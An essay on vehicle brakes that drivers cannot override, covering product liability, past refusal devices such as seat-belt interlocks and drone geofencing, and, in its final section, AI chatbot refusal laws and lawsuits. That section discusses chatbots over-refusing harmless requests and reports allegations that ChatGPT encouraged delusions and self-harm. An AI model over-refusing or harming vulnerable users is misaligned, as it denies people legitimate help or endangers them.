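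Governments have also accepted devices that drivers cannot override. The EU has required fixed speed limiters in heavy trucks since the 1990s, and ignition interlocks stop drunk drivers from starting their cars. But a limiter only has to compare the truck's speed with a number, and an interlock only has to measure alcohol in the breath of someone a court has already convicted. Rules seem to be much harder to pass when the vehicle has to judge an ordinary driver from indirect signs, as both a passive drunkenness detector and an attack detector would.

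An anti-ramming mandate could also save far fewer lives. NHTSA expects its car standard to save at least 360 lives a year in the United States alone, whereas terrorist ramming has killed about 13.5 people a year in the entire West. AEB already provides most of its potential benefit to pedestrians even with an override, because merely distracted drivers don't try to override it.

The exception is a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake, which may register as a deliberate override. Removing the override in that situation would save people in ordinary accidents as well as in attacks, so it is probably the easiest change to persuade a regulator to require.

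## Who pays when a vehicle stops wrongly or fails to stop?

Even if regulators allowed brakes that a driver could not override, carmakers would face the risk of lawsuits. A driver whose car stopped for no reason on a motorway could sue the manufacturer over the crash that followed. Someone run over by an attacker could also sue, arguing that the manufacturer should have built the car to stop the attack. The driver would have a much better chance of winning, which gives carmakers a reason to leave such brakes out.

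### What a claimant has to prove

American product liability law differs from state to state, but a claimant who challenges a vehicle's design must usually show that the design was defective, meaning unreasonably dangerous, and that the defect caused the injury. In many states the claimant shows the defect by pointing to a reasonable alternative design, a practical change that would have reduced the danger without creating worse ones. The manufacturer must usually allow for foreseeable misuse, such as speeding, as well as proper use.

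A manufacturer can argue that someone else's later act was a "superseding cause" that broke the causal link between the design and the injury. A deliberate crime is the classic example. But a crime doesn't break that link if it is the danger the defendant had a duty to guard against. For example, a hotel with broken locks can still be liable for a burglary.

| Test | Car brakes for no reason | Attacker drives into a crowd |
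|---|---|---|
| Defect | The car did something nobody wanted. | The car did what its driver told it to do. |
| Reasonable alternative design | Other cars may brake wrongly less often. | The closest design is a prototype. |
| Foreseeable misuse | The driver was probably using the car normally. | Attacks are well known, so a manufacturer can foresee them. |
| Causation | The braking led directly to the crash, though the driver behind may share the blame. | The attacker's crime comes between the design and the injury. |

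For an attack victim, the alternative design is probably the hardest part of a claim to prove. IAV tested its Amok Safety Lock only with virtual pedestrians, and a court would have to weigh the lives such a brake might save against the harm from wrongful stops.

### Claims over false braking

The main lawsuits over false braking concern what owners paid for their cars rather than injuries. In the largest American case, drivers from ten states sued Nissan in 2020, alleging that it had sold them cars whose automatic brakes activated at the wrong times. The case covers some Rogue, Rogue Sport, Altima and Kicks models from 2017 to 2021, according to Claims Journal (2024).

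In March 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let the owners sue as ten statewide classes, according to Nissan's lawyers at Faegre Drinker (2024). He accepted that a single radar problem lay behind all the claims. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that decision on 22 November 2024 because the classes did not meet the legal requirements, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nissan Sheds Class Status in Brake System Defect Suit on Appeal* (2024). It sent the case back to the trial court, where the owners could offer new evidence. The ruling did not decide whether the brakes were defective. Without class status, however, owners would have to sue individually, and few people will pay a lawyer to recover part of the price of a car.

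Other cases are at an earlier stage:

- **California.** In September 2026 a federal judge let Hyundai Tucson drivers continue with claims for breach of warranty, fraud and unjust enrichment over their emergency braking, but dismissed their unfair competition claims, according to Law360's *Hyundai Must Face Trimmed Claims On Braking System*. Hyundai had recalled Tucsons that May for braking too early, though the drivers may be complaining of a different fault.
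- **Australia.** A class action in the Federal Court accuses Tesla of misleading buyers about phantom braking, among other things. The parties were still exchanging evidence in mid-2026 and had not settled, according to Levine (2025), in *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update*.
- **France.** Eleven drivers filed a legal complaint over sudden braking, one of them after a car stopped on a motorway at 100 km/h, according to Topalidou (2026), in *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’*. The transport ministry is investigating.

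A person injured in such a crash has a simpler case than an owner who feels cheated, because the injured person can sue alone and point to a specific loss. The manufacturer's best reply today is often that the driver could have cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator. The carmakers' representative at the UN said much the same when France raised the problem. A manufacturer that removed the override would lose this argument and be solely responsible for a decision it now shares with the driver.

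### Suits after attacks

On 31 October 2017 an attacker drove a pickup down a Manhattan bicycle path, killing eight people and injuring 11. He had rented it that day from a Home Depot store in New Jersey. Victims and relatives sued Home Depot for negligent entrustment, which means supplying something dangerous to a person the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. They argued that the staff should have noticed warning signs listed in FBI bulletins.

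In September 2019 the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, let the claim against Home Depot proceed in *Grandelli v City of New York*. Only Home Depot knew how the attacker had behaved in the shop, so the judge wanted some evidence before deciding. He also declined to rule that the attack was a superseding cause, because earlier vehicle attacks arguably made this one foreseeable.

In *Grandelli v City of New York* (2025), the New York Appellate Division unanimously dismissed the claims against Home Depot on 15 April 2025. The attacker had shown a valid driving licence, an insurance card and a credit card in his own name, and an employee testified that he behaved normally. The court therefore found that the company had no special knowledge that would have made renting to him unreasonably dangerous. The judges did not need to decide whether a terrorist's crime relieves a company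 of liability. No one in the case against Home Depot argued that the pickup should have had technology to stop it from hitting people.

Home Depot also relied on the **Graves Amendment**, a 2005 federal law that generally protects vehicle rental companies from liability merely for owning a vehicle. New York law otherwise makes owners pay for harm caused by anyone who drives their vehicle negligently with their permission.

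Rental companies remain liable for their own negligence, so the trial judge found that the amendment did not end the case. In another case, New York courts refused Home Depot the amendment's protection because it had not shown that the accident happened during the rental period, and it might have maintained the vehicle badly. But a company need not investigate the driving record of a renter who has a valid licence, according to another ruling published by FindLaw.

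The Graves Amendment also gives rental companies little reason to equip their fleets with geofencing or strict speed limiters. A victim could argue that renting out a truck without a limiter was negligent, but would have to persuade a court that ordinary care requires equipment that hardly any rental company has.

Turo, a platform on which people rent out their own cars, confirmed that the pickup in the New Orleans attack was rented through it (ABC News, *Turo-rented cars were involved in 2 deadly incidents this New Year's*). Six injured people and the father of a man who died filed the first suit in January 2025, accusing the city and two contractors of failing to protect the crowd (ABC News, *Lawsuit by New Orleans truck attack victims says city, contractors failed*). A second suit in the same court, Orleans Parish Civil District Court, is against the same defendants (Insurance Journal,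 *Lawsuit Alleges City Failed to Protect Revelers in New Orleans Truck Attack*, 2025). The law firms behind the second suit represented 35 survivors and relatives by December 2025, according to one of the firms, Romanucci & Blandin (2025).

Neither suit names Turo or Ford, the pickup's maker, as a defendant. Other suits may, but leaving them out is understandable, because the victims can say exactly what a barrier across Bourbon Street would have done, whereas a claim against Ford would depend on a brake that no carmaker sells.

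Turo's position under the Graves Amendment is less clear than Home Depot's. The amendment protects owners in the rental business, but private individuals own the cars on Turo, and the company tries to avoid being classed as a rental company, according to The American Prospect. Turo may not need the amendment, since a rule that makes owners pay would not normally apply to a company that doesn't own the car.

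### The missing immobilisers

The closest precedent for suing a carmaker over a missing safeguard concerns theft. Between 2011 and 2022 Hyundai and Kia sold 25 models in the United States without engine immobilisers. After teenagers publicised the weakness online in 2020, thefts rose sharply, and some thieves hit pedestrians. Seventeen cities and towns sued over the cost of dealing with the thefts and accidents, according to the Ninth Circuit's *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor Am. Inc* (2025).

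The companies argued that they had no duty to protect cities from criminals. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument under Wisconsin and Ohio law in *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (20 June 2025). In Wisconsin, everyone owes a duty of ordinary care to anyone their actions might foreseeably harm, and this duty covers car design. For Ohio, the judges relied on a 2002 decision that let Cincinnati sue gun manufacturers. They distinguished a duty to design a product reasonably from a duty to control what criminals do with it.

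This was only a partial victory for the cities. Eight days before the appeal ruling, *Ohio Law Bars Cities' Negligence Claims Against Hyundai, Kia* (Patti, 2025) reported that a federal court in California had found that Ohio's product liability law barred negligence claims by five Ohio cities. The appeals court ruled only on whether a duty existed.

It was unsure about New York and referred the question to that state's highest court, which agreed on 16 September 2025 to answer it (*City of Buffalo v Hyundai Motor Am., Inc*, New York Court of Appeals, 2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, urged the judges not to create a duty to guard against crime merely because the crime was foreseeable. The case settled on 3 April 2026, apparently before they answered. Insurers are still pursuing their own theft claims. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit reinstated their claims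 against the Korean parent companies, but its ruling addressed whether California courts could hear them, according to Santiago (2026), in *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents*.

An attack victim could make the same argument about reasonable design, but the facts would support it much less well. Immobilisers had been standard in the industry since the 1990s, and Hyundai and Kia fitted them to some of their more expensive models. The trial judge called the burden of adding them "relatively slight". An immobiliser almost never inconveniences the owner, whereas a brake that overrides the driver would be new and have an unknown error rate.

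New York precedent is also unfavourable to claims against manufacturers. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the state's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed no duty to the relatives of people killed with handguns. The court was concerned about the very large number of possible claimants and the many steps between the factory and the shooting. It also noted that the guns were not defective and, if anything, worked "too well", and a truck driven by an attacker likewise works as designed.

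But the judges in *Hamilton* also asked whether the manufacturers could realistically have prevented the harm. Carmakers today can plausibly argue that they could not. If one of them sold a reliable anti-ramming brake, its competitors would find that argument much harder to make.

### Would certification settle the matter?

Graciano and colleagues, engineers at IAV, write that once regulators and the law accept a process for testing the Amok Safety Lock, the question of liability is "automatically addressed".

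In the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles, meeting a federal safety standard usually does not protect them from liability. The federal vehicle safety law states that compliance does not exempt anyone from liability under the common law, the body of rules that judges have developed. A standard is normally a minimum, so a jury can find that a careful manufacturer would have done more.

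An important exception is that a state court may not hold a manufacturer liable for choosing one technology over another if preserving that choice was an important aim of the federal standard. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Geier* (2000) to block a claim over a missing airbag, because the regulator had wanted a mix of restraint systems. In *Williamson* (2011), it allowed a claim over a seat that had only a lap belt, because preserving the choice was not an important aim of that standard.

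Bridget Bade, one of the three Ninth Circuit judges, would have dismissed the immobiliser claims for the same reason as in *Geier*. She argued that the federal theft standard was written to leave the choice of device open. The trial judge had disagreed, and Bade's two colleagues did not consider the point. A claim that a car should have overridden its driver would raise a similar dispute about whether NHTSA had deliberately left the override to manufacturers or had only set a minimum for braking.

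Certification would still help a manufacturer by making the system legal to sell and giving it good evidence that it had been careful. But tests can't rule out very rare errors, and a person injured by one could still sue. To settle liability, lawmakers would have to limit it expressly, as Congress did for rental companies.

### The new European rules

In the European Union, injury claims would increasingly fall under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive. It entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products that reach the market after the 2026 deadline, so the old rules will still cover most cars on the road for years.

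As before, the injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The biggest change for braking systems is that software, including AI systems, now clearly counts as a product, whether built into something or sold separately (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). A supplier of braking software could therefore be liable alongside the carmaker. A carmaker remains responsible for defects in the updates it controls, even if the car was sound when it left the factory.

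A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several other provisions would matter to someone hurt by a wrongful stop or an attack:

- **Safety products.** If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must take into account any failure to do so. A car's purpose is transport, but the software for an anti-ramming brake would have no other purpose.
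- **Obvious malfunctions.** A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This would help a driver whose car stopped on an empty motorway.
- **Acts of third parties.** If a defect and another person's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced. An attacker's crime would not excuse a defective brake.
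- **Better products.** A product is not defective merely because a better one exists. This protects a carmaker that leaves harm refusal out.

The directive covers injury and damage to other property, but not a car's loss of value. French drivers whose cars frightened them without causing injury or damaging other property would need to use other laws.

Compliance with a regulation protects a European manufacturer only if the regulation caused the defect. UN Regulation 152 requires that drivers be able to override automatic braking, so a carmaker sued by an attack victim could argue that it was not allowed to build a system without an override. The same defence would not work for weak braking, because the regulation sets only a minimum that manufacturers are free to exceed.

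### Why a carmaker might leave it out

Suppose an anti-ramming brake fitted to every car would prevent five of 13 deaths a year in vehicle attacks, but would also cause 300 wrongful stops, three of which would seriously injure someone. Society would probably want the brake. Carmakers would pay perhaps $2 million for each of the three injuries but receive nothing for the five lives saved.

They might also have to pay for some of the eight deaths that the brake did not prevent. A company that advertises a car that won't run people down encourages buyers and courts to expect exactly that, and it can hardly argue that an attack was beyond anything it had to consider. If each death led to a claim of $10 million with a 5% chance of success, that would add $4 million:

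expected cost of adding the brake = 3 × $2 million + 8 × $10 million × 0.05 = $10 million a year

If a carmaker leaves the brake out, the victims can blame it only for the five deaths that the brake would have prevented. With p as their chance of winning:

expected cost of leaving it out = 5 × $10 million × p = $50 million × p

The brake would reduce the carmakers' liability only if p were above 20%. The figures are invented, but the actual chance is probably far below 20%, because the attacker commits a crime and no alternative design has been proven.

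Carmakers consider more than liability. In the United States they fitted ordinary AEB voluntarily, even though it exposed them to claims over false braking. But AEB protects the buyer from common accidents and can help sell the car. An anti-ramming brake would mainly protect strangers from a buyer who intended to kill them, while honest buyers would bear the risk of wrongful stops.

A government that wanted the brake could change this calculation by requiring manufacturers to fit it and by paying people injured in wrongful stops from a public fund. Limiting manufacturers' liability without such a fund would shift the cost to the injured drivers and passengers, and would give manufacturers less financial reason to make wrongful stops rarer.

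## What happened when other products were built to refuse their users?

Even if carmakers accepted an anti-ramming brake, drivers would have to put up with it for years in ordinary traffic. Nobody has tried that, but governments and manufacturers have built features that block some uses into other products, from car ignitions to photocopiers. Some of these features have lasted for decades, and one lasted little more than a year.

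### The seat-belt interlock

American cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in the front seats had buckled up. NHTSA had wanted passive restraints such as airbags, which protect people without any effort on their part. When these fell behind schedule, NHTSA required this ignition interlock as a stopgap from 15 August 1973, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). Sensors detected whether each front seat was occupied, and the starter worked only if the belt was fastened after the person sat down.

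The interlock was good at detecting an unfastened belt but could not detect whether a belt was needed. The car would not start for an unbelted driver who only wanted to let the engine idle or move a few metres up the drive. A heavy bag on the passenger seat could also register as an unbelted passenger.

The seat-belt interlock still had a large effect at first. In a survey of 19 cities, about 67% of drivers in 1974 cars wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light. The gain shrank as owners disconnected or bypassed the interlock. NHTSA had some warning of this from the one study it had funded beforehand, which used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock and about 50% with a reminder alone, but the difference was not significant. A third of each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

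NHTSA later linked the opposition partly to low belt use, which was only 11 to 14% of Americans at the time, according to Marist Poll. Most drivers therefore had to learn a new habit for every trip. Congress received many angry letters, and the House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, as TIME's *SAFETY* reported. The U.S. Congress' *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*, dated 27 October 1974, banned mandates for interlocks and continuous buzzers just over 14 months after the interlock became compulsory.

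NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds, which barely increased belt use. At Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers wore belts in rental cars with the new reminder and 12.8% in cars with none. Belt use eventually reached 75%, mostly because states passed belt laws and the police enforced them. People accepted fines more readily than they had accepted the interlock.

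The case is a somewhat pessimistic guide to how drivers would react to anti-ramming brakes. A seat belt mainly protects the person wearing it, and many drivers felt that the risk was theirs to take, an argument that doesn't apply to driving into a crowd.

### Alcohol interlocks

The alcohol interlock also stops a car from starting, but it is fitted mostly to the cars of people the police have caught driving drunk. The driver blows into a device wired to the ignition, and in most American states the car won't start if the reading is above 0.02, a quarter of the usual legal limit of 0.08. The driver must also take further tests at random intervals during the journey, according to *In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts* (Walford, 2026).

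MADD's *Ignition Interlock Report* (2026) counts 5,695,274 blocked starts at an alcohol concentration of 0.08 or above between December 2006 and December 2025, including 336,883 in 2025. The total at 0.02 or above is 44.3 million, so about 87% of these blocked starts involved drivers below the usual legal limit of 0.08.

A blocked start shows only that someone gave a breath sample above the threshold and the car did not start at that moment. It doesn't show that the device prevented a crash, since most drunk journeys end without one, or that the person stayed off the road, since they might have taken another car or tried again after sobering up a little. Someone who tries three times in an evening may add three blocked starts to the total. Some drivers may even use the device to check whether they are sober enough to drive.

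The figures come from the companies that supply the devices. MADD does not give the number of devices in use, so we can't calculate a rate per driver. Some of the changes also seem unlikely to reflect changes in behaviour. For example, New Hampshire's count rose from 1,173 in 2023 to 5,048 in 2024, then fell to 1,006.

Studies of reoffending are better evidence. MADD cites a meta-analysis by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which found 67% fewer repeat offences with interlocks than with licence suspension alone. Drivers who accept an interlock may be more willing to change than those who don't, which would exaggerate the benefit in studies without random assignment. But a randomised trial of repeat offenders in Maryland in the 1990s found that interlocks reduced alcohol-related traffic violations by about 65% during the first year.

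The effect of an ignition interlock seems to depend heavily on the device staying in the car. MADD acknowledges that people can relapse after its removal, and wants states to extend the period for drivers who keep failing the breath test. Removal would then depend on the driver's behaviour instead of a fixed date, but 21 states don't require it of all offenders.

The alcohol interlock has been a political success. In 2006 only New Mexico required it for every convicted drunk driver, and now 34 states and Washington, D.C., do. Drivers are often better off with the device, because the alternative is a suspended licence. Even so, 37 states let at least some offenders avoid it by waiting until the restriction ends. Congress's attempt to extend the idea to all new cars has stalled.

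### Drones and no-fly zones

DJI, the world's leading maker of small drones, introduced geofencing in 2013, which stopped its drones from taking off in or entering restricted zones. The zones included airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*.

DJI's geofencing could detect a drone's location but not whether its pilot had permission to fly there, so it treated a company inspecting a power plant the same as a trespasser. In 2015 DJI therefore began letting users with verified accounts unlock some zones temporarily (Fortune, 2015).

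DJI later stopped refusing flights altogether and switched to warnings. It made the change in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including France and Germany, in January 2024, and in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June. The remaining EU countries were to follow in January 2025, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*. In the United States, DJI turned its no-fly zones into "enhanced warning zones" on 13 January 2025 and replaced its own map in the app with official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) (DJI, 2025).

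DJI said the change suited the FAA's aims for Remote ID, under which drones broadcast their identity and position so that the authorities can trace them. According to Commercial UAV News, it also fitted the principle that the operator is ultimately responsible. Some people suspected DJI of retaliating because the United States was considering a ban on its products. DJI denied retaliating and said it had long planned the change, according to AOPA's *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*. The first European countries switched a year earlier, which supports the denial.

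DJI had adopted geofencing voluntarily, so it could remove the restriction with a software update. By then regulators could instead deal with trespassing pilots by identifying them and holding them responsible. That works less well against someone who expects to die in a vehicle attack.

### Banknotes

Many colour copiers refuse to copy banknotes, and image software such as Adobe Photoshop refuses to open detailed pictures of them. A group of central banks developed detection software and offered it to manufacturers, which adopted it voluntarily. Adobe confirmed in early 2004 that Photoshop contained it. The restriction applies to every user and there is no official way to switch it off, yet it has lasted more than twenty years.

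Central banks have an advantage over the designers of the other systems because they also design the object that the machine has to recognise. They make millions of identical copies of a banknote and can print features on it that software will detect, whereas pedestrians carry no such mark.

The software detects banknotes but does not distinguish forgeries from legal pictures. American law allows one-sided colour pictures of banknotes if they are much smaller or larger than the real thing, so the software may block a designer working on a legal advertisement, who then loses some time finding another picture. Few people try to copy money, which probably explains why the restriction has caused so little protest. It is hard to say how many forgeries it has prevented, because banknotes have many other security features.

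### 3D printers and gun parts

Supporters of new laws on 3D printers hope to do something similar for guns. People can print gun parts at home from designs they find online, and the finished weapons have no serial numbers. In 2026 legislators in several states proposed requiring printers to check each design and refuse to print gun parts.

*'It's not going to work'* (Lieb, 2026) describes planned software that would compare each design with a digital library of gun parts and reject any that were too similar. An employee of Physna, which develops this kind of search and would benefit from a mandate, calls the technology mature. The head of the Association of 3D Printing supports the legislation but expects it to fail because criminals will find other ways to make guns.

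Gun parts are much harder to recognise than banknotes because nobody designs them to be detected. Lieb quotes Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, who warns that the software could block harmless objects. A pipe can look like part of a gun, and an S-shaped wall hanger can resemble a part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun.

Lieb cites an estimate of just over three million 3D printers worldwide. Suppose each receives 100 designs a year, and the software wrongly rejects one harmless design in a thousand:

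3,000,000 × 100 ÷ 1,000 = 300,000 wrongful refusals a year

That is about eleven times the nearly 27,500 privately made guns recovered in crimes in the United States and reported to federal authorities in 2023. An unknown share of those guns came from printers.

However, a wrongful refusal by a printer is far less serious than one by a car. The printer's user is annoyed and may miss a deadline, but a car that brakes wrongly may be hit from behind. Many prints also take hours, so a person could review a doubtful design before the job started, while a car's braking system has about a second to act.

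The bills have had mixed results:

- **New York** passed the first such law, as part of a budget bill signed on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). An expert group must first recommend standards. The state then has nine months to write rules, unless the group finds that blocking is not technologically feasible, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*. EFF objects that such a finding would only pause the process until another company claimed to have a solution. The requirement would start in 2029 at the earliest.
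- **California** enacted its version on 26 September 2026. The state must check every quarter from July 2027 whether ASTM International, a standards body, has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, officials have two years to write rules, and the sales ban starts a year after that. If no standard exists by July 2029, the duty to check ends, according to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026).
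- **Washington state** considered the strictest wording. Its bill called for blocking that even "a user with significant technical skill" could not override, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026). It died in March 2026, as BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026) records. The state did pass a law against printing guns, according to News From The States, so it restricted what people may do and left the machine alone.

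If a standard appeared just before California's deadline, the ban might not begin until the middle of 2032. Even then, it would not apply to existing printers, according to *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026).

California's June draft was much firmer. It would have banned sales of printers without the technology from December 2029, and required standards for how often the software could reject a harmless design or miss a gun part, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 2047* (2026). The final law leaves these error limits to the officials who write the rules.

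Both states have therefore passed a mandate before anyone has shown that it can work, but they included a way out if it can't. NHTSA was less cautious with the seat-belt interlock, which it required of every carmaker after a single study.

### What made a refusal last?

| Product | Whom it restricts or restricted | What it can recognise | Who can lift the refusal | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
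| Seat-belt interlock | Everyone with a 1974 model car | An unfastened belt, almost exactly | Nobody officially, though many owners disconnected it | No, Congress ended it after 14 months |
| Alcohol interlock | Mostly convicted drunk drivers | Alcohol in the breath | Courts or licensing authorities | Yes, and it has spread |
| DJI's no-fly zones | Pilots of most DJI drones | The drone's position, but not the pilot's permission | Verified users, in some zones | For about 11 years, until warnings replaced it |
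| Banknote detection | Everyone using the copier or software | A banknote, but not a forgery | Not the user | Yes, for over 20 years |
| Gun-part blocking | Buyers of new printers in two states | Uncertain | Probably not the user | Not yet in force |

Accurate detection was clearly not enough, since the seat-belt interlock identified its target at least as well as any of the others and failed fastest. It blocked ordinary people every day for doing something legal that most of them usually did. Banknote detection also restricts everyone, but most users never notice it.

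Alcohol interlocks refuse their users far more often, and blocked 2.7 million starts in 2025. They have lasted because a court or licensing authority has already decided that the driver is a risk, and because few voters expect to need one. DJI's no-fly zones had a fairly precise map and an unlocking procedure, but no law required DJI to keep the zones.

Built-in refusal has therefore lasted where the target was narrow and easy to recognise, so that it rarely blocked honest users, or where the user had already offended. The five cases differ too much to prove a rule, but they fit what has happened with vehicles, where states have begun to require speed limiters for drivers with serious speeding records, much as they did with alcohol interlocks.

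An anti-ramming brake, like banknote detection, would block something that hardly any honest user wants to do. But it would have to recognise people in a moving crowd instead of a printed pattern, and its mistakes could injure someone. A compulsory speed cap in a pedestrian street is more like banknote detection, because it only requires the vehicle's location and few drivers have any reason to go fast there.

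## What do vehicles show about requiring AI systems to refuse?

No carmaker sells a vehicle that prevents its driver from deliberately hitting people, but the major AI companies all sell chatbots that refuse some requests. Their developers face a problem similar to that of IAV's engineers, who wanted to stop a rare dangerous user without obstructing everyone else. AI developers have much more experience with this problem, because a popular chatbot handles more ambiguous cases in a day than a prototype car ever will.

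### How developers make a model refuse

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text. After this initial training, a model will continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. Its developers then train it further by rewarding answers they approve of, including some refusals. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored across the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, so an inspector cannot read it as a list of forbidden questions.

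Many developers also add filters, which are separate, usually smaller models that check the request, the answer or both, and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. Like AEB, a filter monitors for one kind of danger and intervenes from outside. Companies can also restrict a capable model to vetted customers, much as DJI let verified users unlock some of its no-fly zones.

### Refusal, process or disclosure?

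Recent laws in California and the European Union deal with refusal, but mostly by requiring companies to have a procedure for it.

| Law | What it requires | Kind of duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | A published protocol against suicide and self-harm content, and annual reports | Process and disclosure | In force; reports start in July 2027 |
| California, Adam's Law | Reasonable measures against chatbots encouraging children to harm themselves or others, plus risk assessments and audits | Process, with a qualified duty to refuse | Main duties start in July 2027 |
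| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Assessment and reduction of large-scale risks | Process, with disclosure to the regulator | In force since August 2025 |
| EU, intimate images | Adequate safeguards in systems that could foreseeably produce sexual images of children or of people who have not consented | Closest to a required refusal | Applies since 2 December |

The first Californian law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Such a chatbot may not talk to anyone unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law requires operators to have a protocol but leaves its contents largely to them.

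Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, goes further for children. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving advice from ChatGPT, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, supported the law. The law requires "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm or to injure other people (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

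When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the statute requires it either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, if that is safe, or to give the child direct access to a crisis line. Lecher describes a stricter rule, under which operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

A stricter approach had already failed in California. A 2025 bill would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, among other things. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might amount to banning the technology for minors, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The Bundestag committee had the same difficulty with brakes. Nobody can sell a system that must never make a mistake, so lawmakers either give up or ask for reasonable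 efforts.

The EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models also concern process. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a voluntary code of practice, lists filters, vetted access and training a model to refuse as examples of suitable safeguards. Before releasing a model, companies that sign the code send the EU's AI Office a report that lists the topics on which they intend the model to refuse. A company may also meet these duties without following the code, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The AI Office's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

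The EU's ban on certain sexual images is much closer to a mandate. Lawmakers had pressed for it since late 2025, when people used the chatbot Grok to undress others in pictures, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. The ban, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, covers tools made to produce such images and any system that produces them as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and lacks adequate safeguards. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to another law firm, Paul, Weiss. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory part of the law, mention refusal training and filters as possible safeguards. A company may choose its own method, but in practice its system has to refuse to produce these images.

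None of these four laws expressly requires a chatbot to refuse an adult who wants help with driving into a crowd, but companies train their models to refuse such requests.

### Lawsuits over failures to refuse

In the United States, much of the pressure on AI companies to make their systems refuse requests comes from lawsuits. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. More than a dozen private suits allege similar harms. OpenAI points to its protections for different age groups and says it wants to work with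 the states on industry-wide rules.

These are allegations, and no court has yet decided what a chatbot must refuse. But suits over harmful answers encourage AI companies to over-refuse, meaning to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a user is unlikely to recover much if a chatbot declines to help with his chemistry homework. Liability has the opposite effect on carmakers, whose main legal risk would be stopping the wrong driver, so it discourages them from building cars that refuse to do harm. The main limit on over-refusal by chatbots is that annoyed customers can switch to a competitor.

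### Inferring intent from words

A nurse, a novelist, the parent of a toddler who has found the packet, and a person thinking of suicide might all use the same words to ask an AI model how many painkillers are dangerous. The model has the same difficulty as a car whose driver has not braked, because the evidence fits several intentions and only one of them is bad.

In some ways an AI model is better placed than a car to judge intent, because it may have a long conversation to draw on, whereas the car has a second or two of pedal and steering data. But a user can lie to the model, for example by claiming to be a nurse, much more easily than a driver can disguise a truck heading for a Christmas market.

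The case for emergency brakes that detect danger instead of motive also applies only partly to chatbots. A brake can engage once the danger is plain, but a chatbot usually answers much earlier. A person still has to act on the answer elsewhere, so the chatbot can't wait until the last moment to refuse.

For a few subjects, such as how to make a nerve agent, the answer is dangerous enough that the user's motive hardly matters, and a model can refuse nearly everyone. Deciding what to refuse is harder with intimate images, because a filter can detect nudity but not whether the person pictured consented. The same image may be lawful or prohibited depending on that consent.

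### Should every machine refuse violence?

Some researchers would have AI refuse harmful uses of physical machines as well as harmful requests to chatbots. In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) propose AI that locks a gun when firing it would be unethical, and suggest the same for other machines that people use to do great harm, including cars.

Two simulations tested the idea with a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from premises written in formal logic. In the first, the program proved in under a second that the attacker's gun must be locked, because killing an innocent person stops that person from pursuing any goal. In the second, it proved in three seconds that a gun must stay usable, because killing the attacker would save four police officers.

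The second proof relies on the doctrine of double effect, a principle that permits some acts with bad side effects. Roughly, the act must not be forbidden in itself, it must do more good than harm, the person must intend only the good, and the harm must not be the means to the good. Whether shooting an attacker meets the last condition is debatable, since the police save the others by disabling him.

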